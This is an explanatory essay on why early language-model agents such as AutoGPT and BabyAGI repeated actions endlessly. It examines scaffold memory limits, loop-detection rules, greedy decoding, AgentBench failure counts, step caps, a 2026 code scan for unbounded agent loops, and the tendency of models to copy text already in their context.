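# Why early language-model agents got stuck repeating actions, and how far training removed the problem

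## How the agents of 2023 worked and what counts as a loop

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, asking a language model at each step what to do next. A step may be a web search, an edit to a file or a command on a computer. In the spring of 2023 two free agents, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, drew wide attention because they put OpenAI's GPT models, which most people knew from conversation, in charge of whole projects. In many runs the agent repeated one search or command, or kept revising its plan, and never finished. There are four main explanations. The program around the model may have been faulty. Language models may tend to copy whatever is in their recent text. The models of 2023 had not been trained on their own actions, which may be the real cause. Or they may have been too weak to find another way. The explanations lead to different predictions about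 how much of the repetition goes away once developers train models to act.

### One cycle of an agent

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. A chat-tuned model is then trained further to follow instructions and answer users in conversation. After both stages the model still only produces text, so other software has to act on that text to do something like open a web page.

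The scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs the actions it writes and feeds back the results. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, use the word for the tools and prompting strategies available to a base model. Other researchers call the scaffold a "harness".

Suppose a user asks which of two bridges is older. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of permitted actions, the user's question and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes an action, say a search for the first bridge. The scaffold finds the search command in the model's text, runs it, and gets back an observation, here the opening of an encyclopedia article. It adds the action and the observation to the record and sends the model the longer prompt. The full record of task, actions and observations is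 called the trajectory.

The model retains nothing between these calls. Its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during the run, and each call starts from only the text in the prompt. An agent can use at step nine something it read at step two only if the scaffold includes that text in the prompt again. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, so in a long run the scaffold has to drop or summarize older material. Once an action is no longer in the prompt, the model cannot tell that it happened.

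*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as repeating the cycle until it completes the task or reaches a bound such as a maximum number of turns, a time limit or a budget. To signal that the task is complete, the model usually has to write an agreed phrase or command, but the scaffold can enforce a bound whatever the model writes. Hou and colleagues treat iteration as normal and often legitimate. The fault that concerns them is a path through the program that can keep triggering costly actions with no effective bound.

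### ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The pattern behind most of these programs comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. Their idea was to let the model write thoughts as well as actions. A thought is a sentence of reasoning, such as a plan or a remark that the last page did not contain the answer. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the record, so later steps can build on it. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the context at step *t* is

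*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and the model picks the next action according to a probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). Nothing appears to the right of the bar except the record. A thought simply extends it.

Yao and colleagues tested the pattern with PaLM-540B, a Google model that they did not train any further for the main experiments. Two of their four test sets, HotpotQA and Fever, required looking things up in Wikipedia. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from at least two passages, and Fever has claims that the model must judge true, false or undecidable. The prompt opened with worked examples written by people, six for HotpotQA and three for Fever. The model had three commands. One searched for an article and returned its first five sentences, or five similar titles if no such article existed. Another found the next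 sentence on the page that contained a given phrase. The last, "finish", submitted an answer and ended the run. One version combined ReAct with ordinary reasoning. In that version, if the agent had not finished within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever, the scaffold fell back on a majority vote among answers the model produced without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues found that more steps did not help. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA took seven steps, and 1.33% on Fever took five.

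AutoGPT applied a similar pattern to open-ended goals. Toran Bruce Richards put it on GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). *Decoding Auto-GPT* (Grootendorst) follows one run whose goal is a recipe for vegan chocolate. GPT-4 first names the agent RecipeGPT and writes a set of goals for it. The scaffold puts the name and goals into the prompt, along with the permitted commands and a summary of past events, which at the start is just a note that the agent has been created. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command, in this case a web search. The scaffold runs the search and saves the output.

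The model received only part of that record on the next cycle. AutoGPT turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that let a database retrieve old steps by similarity of meaning. An early version of the code fetched up to ten stored items related to the last nine messages and discarded some of them if the prompt ran past 2,500 tokens. It then filled the remaining room with recent messages, newest first, keeping 1,000 tokens free for the reply. So an action from twenty steps back reached the model only if the database returned it.

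A run of AutoGPT ended when the model wrote a "task complete" command or the user interrupted it. By default, the user approved each command. A continuous mode skipped approval, and AutoGPT's user guide warns that this mode "may cause your AI to run forever". Users could set a limit on the number of cycles. OpenAI charged for every call, so a runaway agent cost its user money.

BabyAGI was simpler. The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima shared the original on 28 March 2023 and then cut it to 140 lines. The GitHub user papiguy keeps a copy of Nakajima's description in *babyagi*. The program kept a list of tasks instead of one growing record, and each cycle made three separate calls to the model. The first call took the top task and wrote a result, the second proposed new tasks based on that result, and the third reordered the list.

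Each call received different information about earlier work. *BabyAGI*, a transcription of the prompts, shows that the second call received the objective, the latest result, the task that had produced it and the list of unfinished tasks, with an instruction not to overlap with the unfinished ones. It did not receive the tasks completed earlier. The first call received the names of past tasks but not their results, as the blogger techy8855 points out in annotations to the code. Its prompt could therefore list "researched competitors" as a past task without including the findings.

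Nakajima's first version also could not act. Kahn reports that it did not execute its responses. LangChain is a toolkit that links prompts together, and its *BabyAGI User Guide* introduces BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The "result" of a task was more text from the model, so no event in the outside world could show that a task had failed. Other developers soon added real tools. Nakajima describes the program as an infinite loop, so the user had to stop it. According to the toolkit's *BabyAGI* page, LangChain's own version ran until the task list was empty or the number of cycles hit a maximum. The list might never empty, because one call in every cycle existed to add tasks.

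### Three tests for a loop

Programmers call any repeating cycle a loop, including the normal one that every agent runs. In studies of agent failure, the word means only repeating an action, or a short cycle of actions, without gaining new information or making progress. Whether a step made progress is a matter of judgment, so researchers with thousands of trajectories to check have settled on several rules that a computer can apply.

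Pan and colleagues call an agent stuck if it repeats the same action three times in a row, regardless of what the environment returns. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) pairs each tool call with its result and counts a step as a looping action if the same pair occurred at any earlier point in the run, ignoring differences in the call's spacing and argument order. A run with at least one such step counts as a looping run. Another possible rule flags an action if its text is nearly identical to that of an earlier one, for example if the two share 80% of their characters in order.

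The rules can give different results for the same short run. In the invented trajectory below, an agent tries to repair a shopping program that fails one of its tests.

| Step | Action | Observation | Three in a row | Same call, same observation | Near-identical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run_tests() | 1 failed: total is 90, expected 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | edit(line 12, "rate = 0.05") | saved | – | – | – |
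| 3 | run_tests() | 1 failed: total is 95, expected 100 | – | – | flagged |
| 4 | search("discount rate") | no matches | – | – | – |
| 5 | search("discount rates") | no matches | – | – | flagged |
| 6 | search("discount rate") | no matches | – | flagged | flagged |

This run contains no loop under Pan and colleagues' rule, and one looping action, at step 6, under Chen and colleagues' rule. The text comparison flags three steps, including step 3 by mistake. In that step the agent reruns the tests after an edit and learns from the new total of 95 that the edit moved the program in the right direction. The comparison is right to flag step 5, since the added "s" was unlikely to matter. Chen and colleagues' rule misses that step because the arguments differ.

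Rerunning a test after an edit is not a loop, because the thing under test has changed. The same goes for polling, which means asking a server repeatedly whether a job is done. Suppose steps 4 to 6 had been three status checks that returned "40%", "80%" and "finished". The agent would have been waiting sensibly, and the three-in-a-row rule would have called it stuck. Comparing observations fixes that case but not every case. If the first two checks had both returned "building", Chen and colleagues' rule would count the second as a looping action, although waiting was the right thing to do. It would also flag a rerun of the tests that fails with exactly the same message as before, even though an unchanged failure after an edit is news: the edit did not work. The rule can err in the other direction as well. It requires observations to match byte for byte, so a clock time printed in the output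 is enough to hide a real loop. (An agent that polls a crashed server all night is looping by any sensible standard, and no rule based on text alone can say at which check the waiting stopped being reasonable.)

These disagreements turn up in real runs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server and got the one at row 3, column 0. After some useful work, it made the identical request twice more and got the same server both times, because it did not mark that server as visited until later in the run. Chen and colleagues count two looping actions there. The three-in-a-row rule counts none, because useful work separated the first request from the other two. The detector in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for programming agents, would not have flagged the run either,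 because by Chen and colleagues' account it requires the same action to return the same observation at least four times in a row. A loop rate, the share of runs that contain a loop, therefore means little unless the rule is stated, and rates based on different rules should not be compared directly.

### Greedy decoding

A setting called temperature affects all of these measurements. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead picks a token at random, weighted by probability, and temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding.

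Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output every time, except in rare cases where hardware rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Suppose a model, given a certain prompt, assigns 60% probability to repeating a search and 40% to opening a file, and treat each action as a single choice. Greedy decoding repeats the search every time that prompt comes up. With sampling, the chance of five repeats in a row on that prompt is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

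Yao and colleagues noticed that their agent often repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not stop. In a footnote, they suspected greedy decoding was the cause. They suggested that comparing several continuations before choosing one might help, but they did not test this. In later measurements, Pan and colleagues also used greedy decoding (temperature zero), as did Chen and colleagues for their main agent.

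Greedy decoding guarantees a repeated action only when the prompt is exactly the same. This can happen when a scaffold fails to record the last step and sends the model an identical prompt. In a ReAct-style agent, however, each cycle adds an action and an observation to the prompt. Greedy decoding then removes the chance that random sampling will pick a different action and break the loop, but it does not explain why the failed action is still the most probable one after the prompt includes its failure.

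## What the early loops looked like and how common they were

Early agents failed in a few ways. Some kept repeating a tool call that had already failed. Some wrote plan after plan and never acted on them. Others finished the work but kept going because the model never declared the task done. An explanation of the looping has to account for all of these behaviors and fit the few counts of these failures that researchers made at the time.

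### Reports from AutoGPT and BabyAGI users

*Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023), a post of 23 April on the blog Thought Eddies, contains a clear case of a repeated tool call. Corin set up an agent called Finance-GPT to pick investments and plan trades. It searched the web for the state of the financial market, searched again for the best-performing stocks and funds, and downloaded an article from Forbes. Then it repeatedly tried to download the same article again. After several failed attempts, Corin suggested looking for mutual funds, but the agent still tried to download the Forbes article.

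Corin started over with the same goals, and the agent failed differently. It produced a five-point plan that began with analyzing the current portfolio and ended with evaluating its performance, followed by the command "do_nothing". When Corin asked for some stocks worth investing in, the agent repeated the same five points, an identical paragraph of self-criticism, and "do_nothing". The goals mention a portfolio but list no holdings, so the first step may have been impossible, but the output never mentioned any missing information.

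A user of OpenAI's forum described something similar in an undated post, *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*. An agent running on GPT-3.5 was supposed to advertise a nonprofit but repeated "Researching" or "Brainstorming for Key ideas" more than 20 times in a row. The user tried every wording they could think of to move it to the next step.

BabyAGI also replanned endlessly, though it produced some work along the way. A reviewer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, who tried both programs when they were new, asked it for five Windows 11 tutorials. BabyAGI listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, but then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. It kept generating new topics until the reviewer pressed Ctrl+C. Much of this follows from the design. The call that proposed new tasks did not include the completed ones,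 and the program had no way to mark the objective as complete.

AutoGPT did have a command for that, so its failures to finish are more informative. New Atlas' *The insane promise*, written about a month after AutoGPT came out, describes an agent that was supposed to find campfire songs. It chose five easy songs and saved their lyrics and chords in text files that were untidy but usable. The agent then started over and browsed music websites for ten or more further steps without adding a song. The reporter stopped it after 94 requests to OpenAI. Those requests were small and cost about 45 cents in total, but the reporter estimated that a 50-step plan with long prompts could cost $14.40.

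The same reporter had not yet seen any AutoGPT run finish. An agent for finding news stories got stuck repeating web searches almost immediately, and one for managing social media did so after 20 steps. But when the reviewer at Tom's Hardware had AutoGPT build a three-page website, the run finished after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps and produced the three files. The reviewer had included stopping among the goals as a precaution, but one run isn't enough to tell whether that instruction made the difference.

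A loop could also break without help, but the agent could still fail the task. In a later test, Corin asked for a simple, healthy recipe. AutoGPT's browsing command, which took a web address and a question, returned a message that the page had no information on finding such a recipe. The agent went back to the same site a few times, then came up with a Tuscan vegetable soup and a link to a page that did not exist.

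These reports don't show how often agents looped, because people whose agent got stuck had more reason to write about it than people whose agent finished, and readers passed the complaints around. Analytics India Magazine, for instance, quoted a Reddit user who had paid for an agent stuck in a loop. The reports do show that the three patterns occurred on ordinary tasks within the first weeks, and that a human suggestion mid-run often did not help.

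### A bar of soap and cabinet 1

The best-documented loop of the period comes from *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tested 29 language models as agents in eight environments, from a database to a card game. (An earlier version by Liu and colleagues, from 2023, covered 27 models.) The appendix prints attempts by gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both chat-tuned models from OpenAI, at the same task in one of these environments, ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. The agent had to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop of a bathroom with four cabinets, two sinks and a toilet. The soap started on the countertop, but it was dirty.

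Gpt-3.5-turbo began sensibly. It went to cabinet 1, opened it, saw only a cloth, and closed it again. Its next four steps were these:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | examine cabinet 2 | cabinet 1 is closed |
| 5 | examine cabinet 1 | cabinet 1 is closed |
| 6 | open cabinet 1 | cabinet 1 is open and holds a cloth |
| 7 | close cabinet 1 | cabinet 1 is closed |

At step 5 the model apologized for the confusion. At step 8 it wrote that it should look elsewhere, then tried "examine cabinet 2" again. Steps 8 to 11 repeat the table exactly, and so do steps 12 to 15. The fourth time, it skipped closing the door. It then wrote "examine cabinet 2" three times in a row, with the same thought each time, before the transcript ends. In 21 steps the model opened cabinet 1 five times, apologized seven times and tried to examine cabinet 2 seven times.

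In this game, an agent has to walk to a piece of furniture before looking at it. The model went to cabinet 1 on its first move, but it never wrote "go to cabinet 2".

At step 4, the agent asked about one cabinet and got an answer about another, probably because of a rule in the scaffold. When a model's output was not valid, Liu and colleagues had the program run the most similar permitted action. An agent standing at cabinet 1 could not examine cabinet 2, and the closest permitted action would have been "examine cabinet 1". Under the instructions, "Nothing happened" meant that the action was invalid and the model should try something else. Gpt-3.5-turbo got a true statement about the wrong cabinet instead of that message, seven times if the last request was handled the same way.

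This run is therefore a poor example of a model ignoring clear feedback, but the model was still partly at fault. According to the instructions, it would also receive a list of permitted actions at every turn, and "go to cabinet 2" should have been on it (the printed transcript omits the lists). By step 12, the record also contained two complete cycles that had achieved nothing.

In every cycle of the transcript, the model correctly wrote that cabinet 1 had no soap and that it should try cabinet 2. But it failed to find an action that would carry out this plan, or to notice that the one it kept choosing did not. These thoughts fit poorly with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the model gradually lost sight of its original plan.

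The run also shows how much loop detection depends on the test used. Chen and colleagues count a step as a looping action if an earlier step had the same call and the same result, which makes every step from 6 to 18 a looping action. The three-in-a-row rule isn't met until step 21. AgentBench applied a similar rule in this environment, failing any run in which the model gave three identical outputs in a row, which is probably why the transcript stops where it does.

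GPT-4 solved the task in 20 steps. It opened each cabinet in turn, then checked both sinks and the toilet. At step 13, before it had looked at the countertop, it concluded that the room had no soap and wrote "Task failed" as its action. The game returned "Nothing happens". GPT-4 then wrote that it must have missed something, checked the toilet again, went to the countertop and found the soap. It washed the soap in a sink and put it back.

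Liu and colleagues credit GPT-4 with self-reflection here, and it did recover, but luck helped. If the game had accepted "Task failed" as a way to quit, the run would have ended in failure at step 13. GPT-4 also received the informative message that gpt-3.5-turbo did not get. Still, across the whole household test, GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of tasks and gpt-3.5-turbo in 16%.

### Counts of failures

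The earliest count comes from the ReAct study, in which Yao and colleagues randomly sampled 50 runs with wrong answers on the HotpotQA question set and labeled the cause of each by hand. They attributed 47% to reasoning errors, a category that includes failing to recover from repetitive steps. Another 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful. In 29%, the answer was right but did not exactly match the official one.

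The 47% is an upper limit on repetition, because the category also covers every other kind of faulty reasoning. Yao and colleagues call repetition a frequent error but give no separate figure for it. The agent answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so 47% of its failures is roughly a third of all runs. The share that failed by looping is smaller, and even the upper limit is imprecise because it comes from 50 labeled runs.

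The behavior also occurred without written thoughts. In a household game, a version of the agent that wrote only actions kept acting as if a pepper shaker were in a sink that did not contain one. So writing a thought before each action can't be the whole cause.

AgentBench is much larger. Its test set has 1,014 problems, and each model had one attempt at each. Liu and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended. A run counted as completed if it ended normally, whether or not the answer was right. It could also end because the model broke the required format, chose an invalid action or overflowed its context window. The remaining category, "Task Limit Exceeded", covers runs that reached the maximum number of rounds and runs in which the model began to repeat itself for many rounds. These are the averages over all models:

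| Environment | Rounds a solution should take | Completed | Invalid format or action | Task limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 8 | 75.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 5 | 37.9% | 53.3% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 15 | 30.1% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 30 | 51.2% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 25 | 14.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 35 | 13.1% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
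| Web shopping | 5 | 54.9% | 17.2% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 56.6% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The two highest figures in the last column are for the knowledge graph, where the agent answers questions by querying a huge database of linked facts, and for the puzzles. The puzzle figure is weak evidence of looping. In each puzzle, the player gets an odd story, such as one about a man who eats turtle soup and then kills himself, and has to work out the background by asking yes-or-no questions. The instructions forbid giving up or asking for a new game, so a model that can't solve the puzzle must keep asking until the rounds run out, even if every question is new and reasonable. These puzzles were hard for every model, and GPT-4 uncovered only 16.6% of the key points on average.

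Low figures can also be misleading. In the card game no run exceeded the limit, but nearly half ended early over an invalid format or action, which left the agent no time to loop. A separate category for loops would have helped, like the one in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which tested agents built on GPT-4. Its testers ended a run if the agent repeated identical or nearly identical commands "without a significant change in the context", and they listed giving up as a different outcome.

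### How many of the AgentBench runs were repeating themselves

Liu and colleagues found repetition in more than 90% of the runs that exceeded the limit. These runs lasted 25.5 rounds on average, against about 8 for completed ones. They counted a run as repetitive if any two of the model's replies in the last ten rounds scored at least 0.8 on Rouge-L, which scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. Identical texts score 1. They used ten rounds because a model may cycle through several actions, as gpt-3.5-turbo did at the cabinet, and two neighboring replies would then look different.

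Liu and colleagues conclude that repetition is the main reason runs exceed the limit, but their test is too loose to support that conclusion. It counts a run as repetitive if ten rounds contain one pair of similar replies, and short replies tend to be similar. Near the end of its successful run, GPT-4 wrote "ACTION: go to sinkbasin 1" and, two steps later, "ACTION: go to countertop 1". These share four of their five words in order, for a score of exactly 0.8, so the run would have counted as repetitive if it had run out of rounds. Liu and colleagues applied the test only to runs that exceeded the limit, so there is no rate for successful runs to compare with the 90%. A match between two long replies, each with a paragraph of thought, is much better evidence of repetition, but the 90% figure includes both kinds of match.

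AgentBench kept each prompt to about 3,500 tokens. When the record grew past that, the scaffold kept the opening instructions, dropped the oldest rounds and inserted a notice of how many messages it had left out. A model could then repeat an action because its first attempt was no longer in the prompt. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues used only the last ten rounds before the scaffold started dropping text. The models therefore wrote the matching replies with the full record in their prompts, so lost history did not cause these repetitions, though it may have lengthened some runs later on.

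All the models also ran with greedy decoding, as the ReAct agent did, and Liu and colleagues give no count at a higher temperature.

### Commercial and open models

Runs exceeded the limit 24.9% of the time for commercial models and 36.9% for open ones, whose weights anyone could download. The open models in the test had at most 70 billion weights each and were much weaker overall, so this is some evidence that stronger models loop less. But the commercial models also completed far more of their runs, 61.5% against 39.1%. When they failed to complete a run, they were about as likely as the open models to continue until the limit, with about 65% of uncompleted runs exceeding it, compared with 61% for open models.

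The figures for individual models are even less consistent. GPT-4 exceeded the limit in 22.6% of runs and gpt-3.5-turbo in 32.0%, which is the expected order. But Meta's largest Llama 2 model exceeded it in 44.2% of runs, and the smallest in 27.1%. CodeGeeX2-6B, a small open model with one of the lowest overall scores, exceeded the limit in only 21.7% of runs, slightly less than GPT-4. It completed over half of its runs, but a run that ends quickly with a wrong answer also counts as completed.

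## First view: the program around the model was at fault

A language model chooses each action from the prompt alone, and the scaffold writes the prompt. If the prompt omits the fact that the agent has already downloaded an article, downloading it again is a reasonable choice even for a perfect model. If the scaffold has no way to stop, the agent will keep going after the work is done. On this view, the loops of 2023 were ordinary software defects, and better engineering should have removed them without any change to the model.

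### Where the memory explanation came from

Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, built an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes and watched it drift to shoelaces. "They get confused," he said of such agents in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, which first ran on 13 April 2023. "They're not able to understand 'I've done this—I'm going in a loop.'" This quotation is behind the common account that AutoGPT's developers blamed the loops on its inability to remember what it had done.

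The article does not connect Omar with AutoGPT, and AutoGPT's creator, Toran Bruce Richards, did not respond to the magazine's interview request. Omar's remark could equally describe an agent whose prompt lacks the record of its past actions or one that has the record and fails to use it. Richards had told another outlet, as quoted by Fast Company Middle East, that existing language models struggled with long-term planning and with adjusting to feedback. He therefore attributed the weakness to the models and built AutoGPT to make up for it.

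Other developers did blame memory. Nick Tindle, a lead maintainer of AutoGPT, said a few months after its release that it struggled to keep track over long periods. *Memory*, a page in the documentation for a similar program called AgentGPT, warns that after a few cycles agents "tend to forget their prior actions". It gives the size of the context window, then about 8,000 tokens, as the reason.

Accounts of AutoGPT's loops also cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which they trace to a Vice article of 4 April 2023. They quote two phrases from it, "finite context window" and "go off the rails". Neither phrase mentions repetition, so the quotes are weak support for a theory of loops in particular.

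### How a finished action dropped out of AutoGPT's prompt

AutoGPT's code is public, so anyone can check the memory explanation against it. Each prompt contained old steps that a database had matched to the latest messages, plus as much recent history as would fit. An early version of *chat.py*, the file that built the prompt, stopped adding history at the first message that did not fit, so one long message could exclude everything older, even messages short enough to fit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, roughly the context window of gpt-3.5-turbo in early 2023, as few as 500 tokens were left for recent messages after the space reserved for the reply, the instructions and the retrieved steps. A single reply in AutoGPT's format could use up much of that. A limit of 8,000 tokens would have left about 4,500.

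(The same file also contains a true endless loop. It deletes retrieved steps one at a time until they and the instructions come to no more than 2,500 tokens. If the instructions alone exceed that, the program keeps deleting from an empty list and never gets under the limit. It makes no calls to the model while doing so, and the user would simply see it freeze.)

Suppose an agent planning a trip looks up a hotel's price at step 3, then spends steps 4 to 20 comparing trains. At step 21, the program searches the database using the recent messages, which are all about trains, so the steps it returns will probably be about trains. The hotel price is still in the database, but the model receives a goal that mentions a hotel and no sign that the agent has looked for one. It is then sensible for the model to look up the price again, and a more capable model would do the same.

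Lost history could explain the agent that New Atlas watched, which saved five campfire songs and then went back to browsing for songs. It is a poor explanation of Finance-GPT, which tried to download the same Forbes article several times in a row. AutoGPT's memory was weakest for old, unrelated actions, but Finance-GPT was repeating one it had just tried. Unless a very long message got in the way, the last failure would have been among the newest messages in the prompt. The database search would have used those same messages to find similar ones, so it would have tended to return earlier failures. Lost history also cannot explain the cabinet loop in AgentBench, because the whole record was still in the prompt.

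### Why BabyAGI's task list need never empty

BabyAGI provides a cleaner case of a design fault. Each cycle removes one task, so if the model proposes *n* new ones, the length of the list changes by *n* − 1. A list that starts with *L*₀ tasks and gains the same number every time has, after *k* cycles,

*L*ₖ = *L*₀ + *k*(*n* − 1)

tasks. With one task at the start and three new ones per cycle, it has 21 tasks after ten cycles and 201 after a hundred. With one new task per cycle it stays at one forever. It shrinks only when the model proposes nothing.

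In a real run *n* varies. If a list starts with one task and empties after exactly ten cycles, the model has proposed nine new tasks in total, an average of less than one per cycle. Each cycle that adds three tasks must be followed by two that add none to bring the list back to its previous length.

This formula doesn't include how well the model does the tasks. If a model completed each task perfectly and then added two useful follow-ups, the list would still grow every time. A better model could in principle notice that the objective was met and propose nothing, but the prompt made this harder by omitting the completed tasks.

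The formula assumes that the call that reorders the list returns every task it receives. But a model rewriting a list can drop items, or replace them all, as the reviewer at Tom's Hardware saw. A run could therefore end by accident, because the model miscopied the list, rather than through a stopping rule.

### Caps, duplicate checks and finish commands

If the program is at fault, the simplest remedy is a step cap, which ends the run after a fixed number of cycles whatever the model writes. Caps are now standard in toolkits for building agents. Hou and colleagues list them in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, among others. LangChain's developers warn in the documentation that switching off its cap may cause an infinite loop.

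A duplicate check compares each proposed action with earlier ones and blocks or flags a match. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Dan Chen, a Sequoia investor who had spent an afternoon reading agents' code, wrote that loops "should be easy to detect" and suggested giving a looping agent a different set of permitted actions. Exact repeats are easy to find, but it is hard to tell a useless repeat from a test that the agent reruns after an edit, and a check that blocks both does harm. Researchers later tested duplicate blocking and better memory in controlled experiments.

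With a finish command such as AutoGPT's, the model decides when to stop. According to the newsletter sudoapps, the program exits when GPT determines that it has achieved its goal, so how well the command works depends on the model's judgment. The agent with the campfire songs could have used the command but kept browsing.

Tindle recommended a workaround that depended less on the model's judgment. Users could write goals with conditions, such as "if this file does not exist, do the research and save it". The file stays on the disk after the step has dropped out of the prompt, so the agent still has to check for the file but does not have to remember doing the research.

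*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) combined a stopping rule with an attempt to learn from the failure. In the household game ALFWorld, its scaffold treated an agent as stuck if it repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The second condition catches loops like the one at the cabinet, where the model cycled through four different actions. The scaffold then ended the attempt and had the model write a note on what had gone wrong. It reset the game and included the note in the next attempt's prompt.

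### A search of 6,549 code repositories

Three years after AutoGPT, some agent programs still had no effective limit on their loops. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published a search for such programs. Their tool, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loops"), uses static analysis, examining source code without running it. They applied it to 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that were built with eight common toolkits and totaled 33 million lines of code.

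IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls and limits. Much of an agent's repetition never appears as a loop in the source code. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file, and the toolkit later calls it and sends the result back to the model. IAL-Scan therefore adds these hidden connections, then looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or tool, or keep lengthening the message history. It discards a cycle if a firm limit covers all of it. An exit that depends on the model's output, such as a finish command, does not count as a firm limit, and neither does a cap on an inner agent that an outer loop can keep restarting.

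This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered them down to 74, and two of the researchers inspected each one. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects and rejected six, a precision of 91.9%. The six rejected candidates did have a limit, but it was in a place that was hard to trace, such as a toolkit's default setting or a counter outside the loop.

Seventeen of the 68 were retries with no maximum, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. One was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. It can repeat this without limit, and the message history grows each time.

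The number of missed faults is much less certain. Hou and colleagues ran two other methods based on GPT-5.5, reviewed 239 places that only those methods had flagged, and found seven real faults that IAL-Scan had missed. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so they have no estimate for the other 6,285. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied between runs. Two repeats on the same candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

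The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, and the true share is probably somewhat higher, but this kind of fault still looks uncommon in 2026. That is partly because many toolkits now apply a cap by default, which IAL-Scan accepts. The figure is also weak evidence of how often agents loop, because Hou and colleagues looked for code that could run without limit and did not count runs that had done so. They explicitly excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that can't be found from the code alone. IAL-Scan would have passed Finance-GPT with a cap of 50 steps, even if the agent had spent all 50 on the Forbes article.

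### What a step cap leaves unsolved

A cap on the number of steps limits how much money a loop wastes, but it doesn't fix the cause of the loop. If 30 runs in 100 get stuck for good, 30 tasks go unfinished whether the cap is 50 steps or 20, though the lower cap wastes less money. A low cap can also end runs that would have succeeded. GPT-4 took 20 steps to put the clean soap on the countertop, so a cap of 15 would have made that run fail.

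Starting over helps only if the second attempt goes differently. If decoding is greedy, the opening prompt is the same and the game responds the same way, the agent will repeat its first attempt. Reflexion avoids this by adding the note to the prompt, but the result then depends on whether the model can identify what went wrong.

The reviewer at Tom's Hardware blamed both the models and the agents, saying that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made plenty of mistakes even when a person wrote every prompt, and that the agents made those mistakes worse by continuing to act on them. That seems right for most of the reported loops, but not for BabyAGI's task list, which could grow without any mistake.

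Dan Chen describes an agent that tries to open a tweet and gets the error "403: Unauthorized". The message is accurate and the agent has just received it, but the agent cannot work out what to do next because it does not account for the possibility that the site might respond differently to a logged-in user. Better bookkeeping, such as a duplicate check, could block a second request for the tweet, and a cap could end the run, but neither would lead the agent to log in. Chen asked for better error handling in the program and also called better models "a must-have".

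## Second view: language models copy the actions already in their context

The agent that could not open a tweet had an accurate error message in its prompt. According to the copying view, the record of a failed action may make a language model more likely to repeat that action, because the model predicts text partly by continuing patterns it has just read. Developers who repair the scaffold, for example by giving the agent better memory, assume that the record makes repetition less likely.

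### Why a repeated sentence becomes more probable

Language models already repeated themselves when they only wrote prose. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows a model continuing an encyclopedia passage about a crater on the Moon. The model adds one new sentence, then writes that the South Crater is on the southern edge of the northern highlands and repeats that sentence over and over.

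To find out why, Xu and colleagues compared the probability a model assigns to a word with and without an earlier copy of its sentence. In their example, the model assigns some probability to "oranges" after "I love". After "I love oranges. I love", it usually assigns more, because "oranges" followed the same words earlier. They tested a model with 750 million parameters on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times and recorded the probability of every token at each repeat.

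A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with each further copy until it leveled off, which Xu and colleagues call self-reinforcement. The effect occurred even with the random strings, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, which makes it more prone to repetition.

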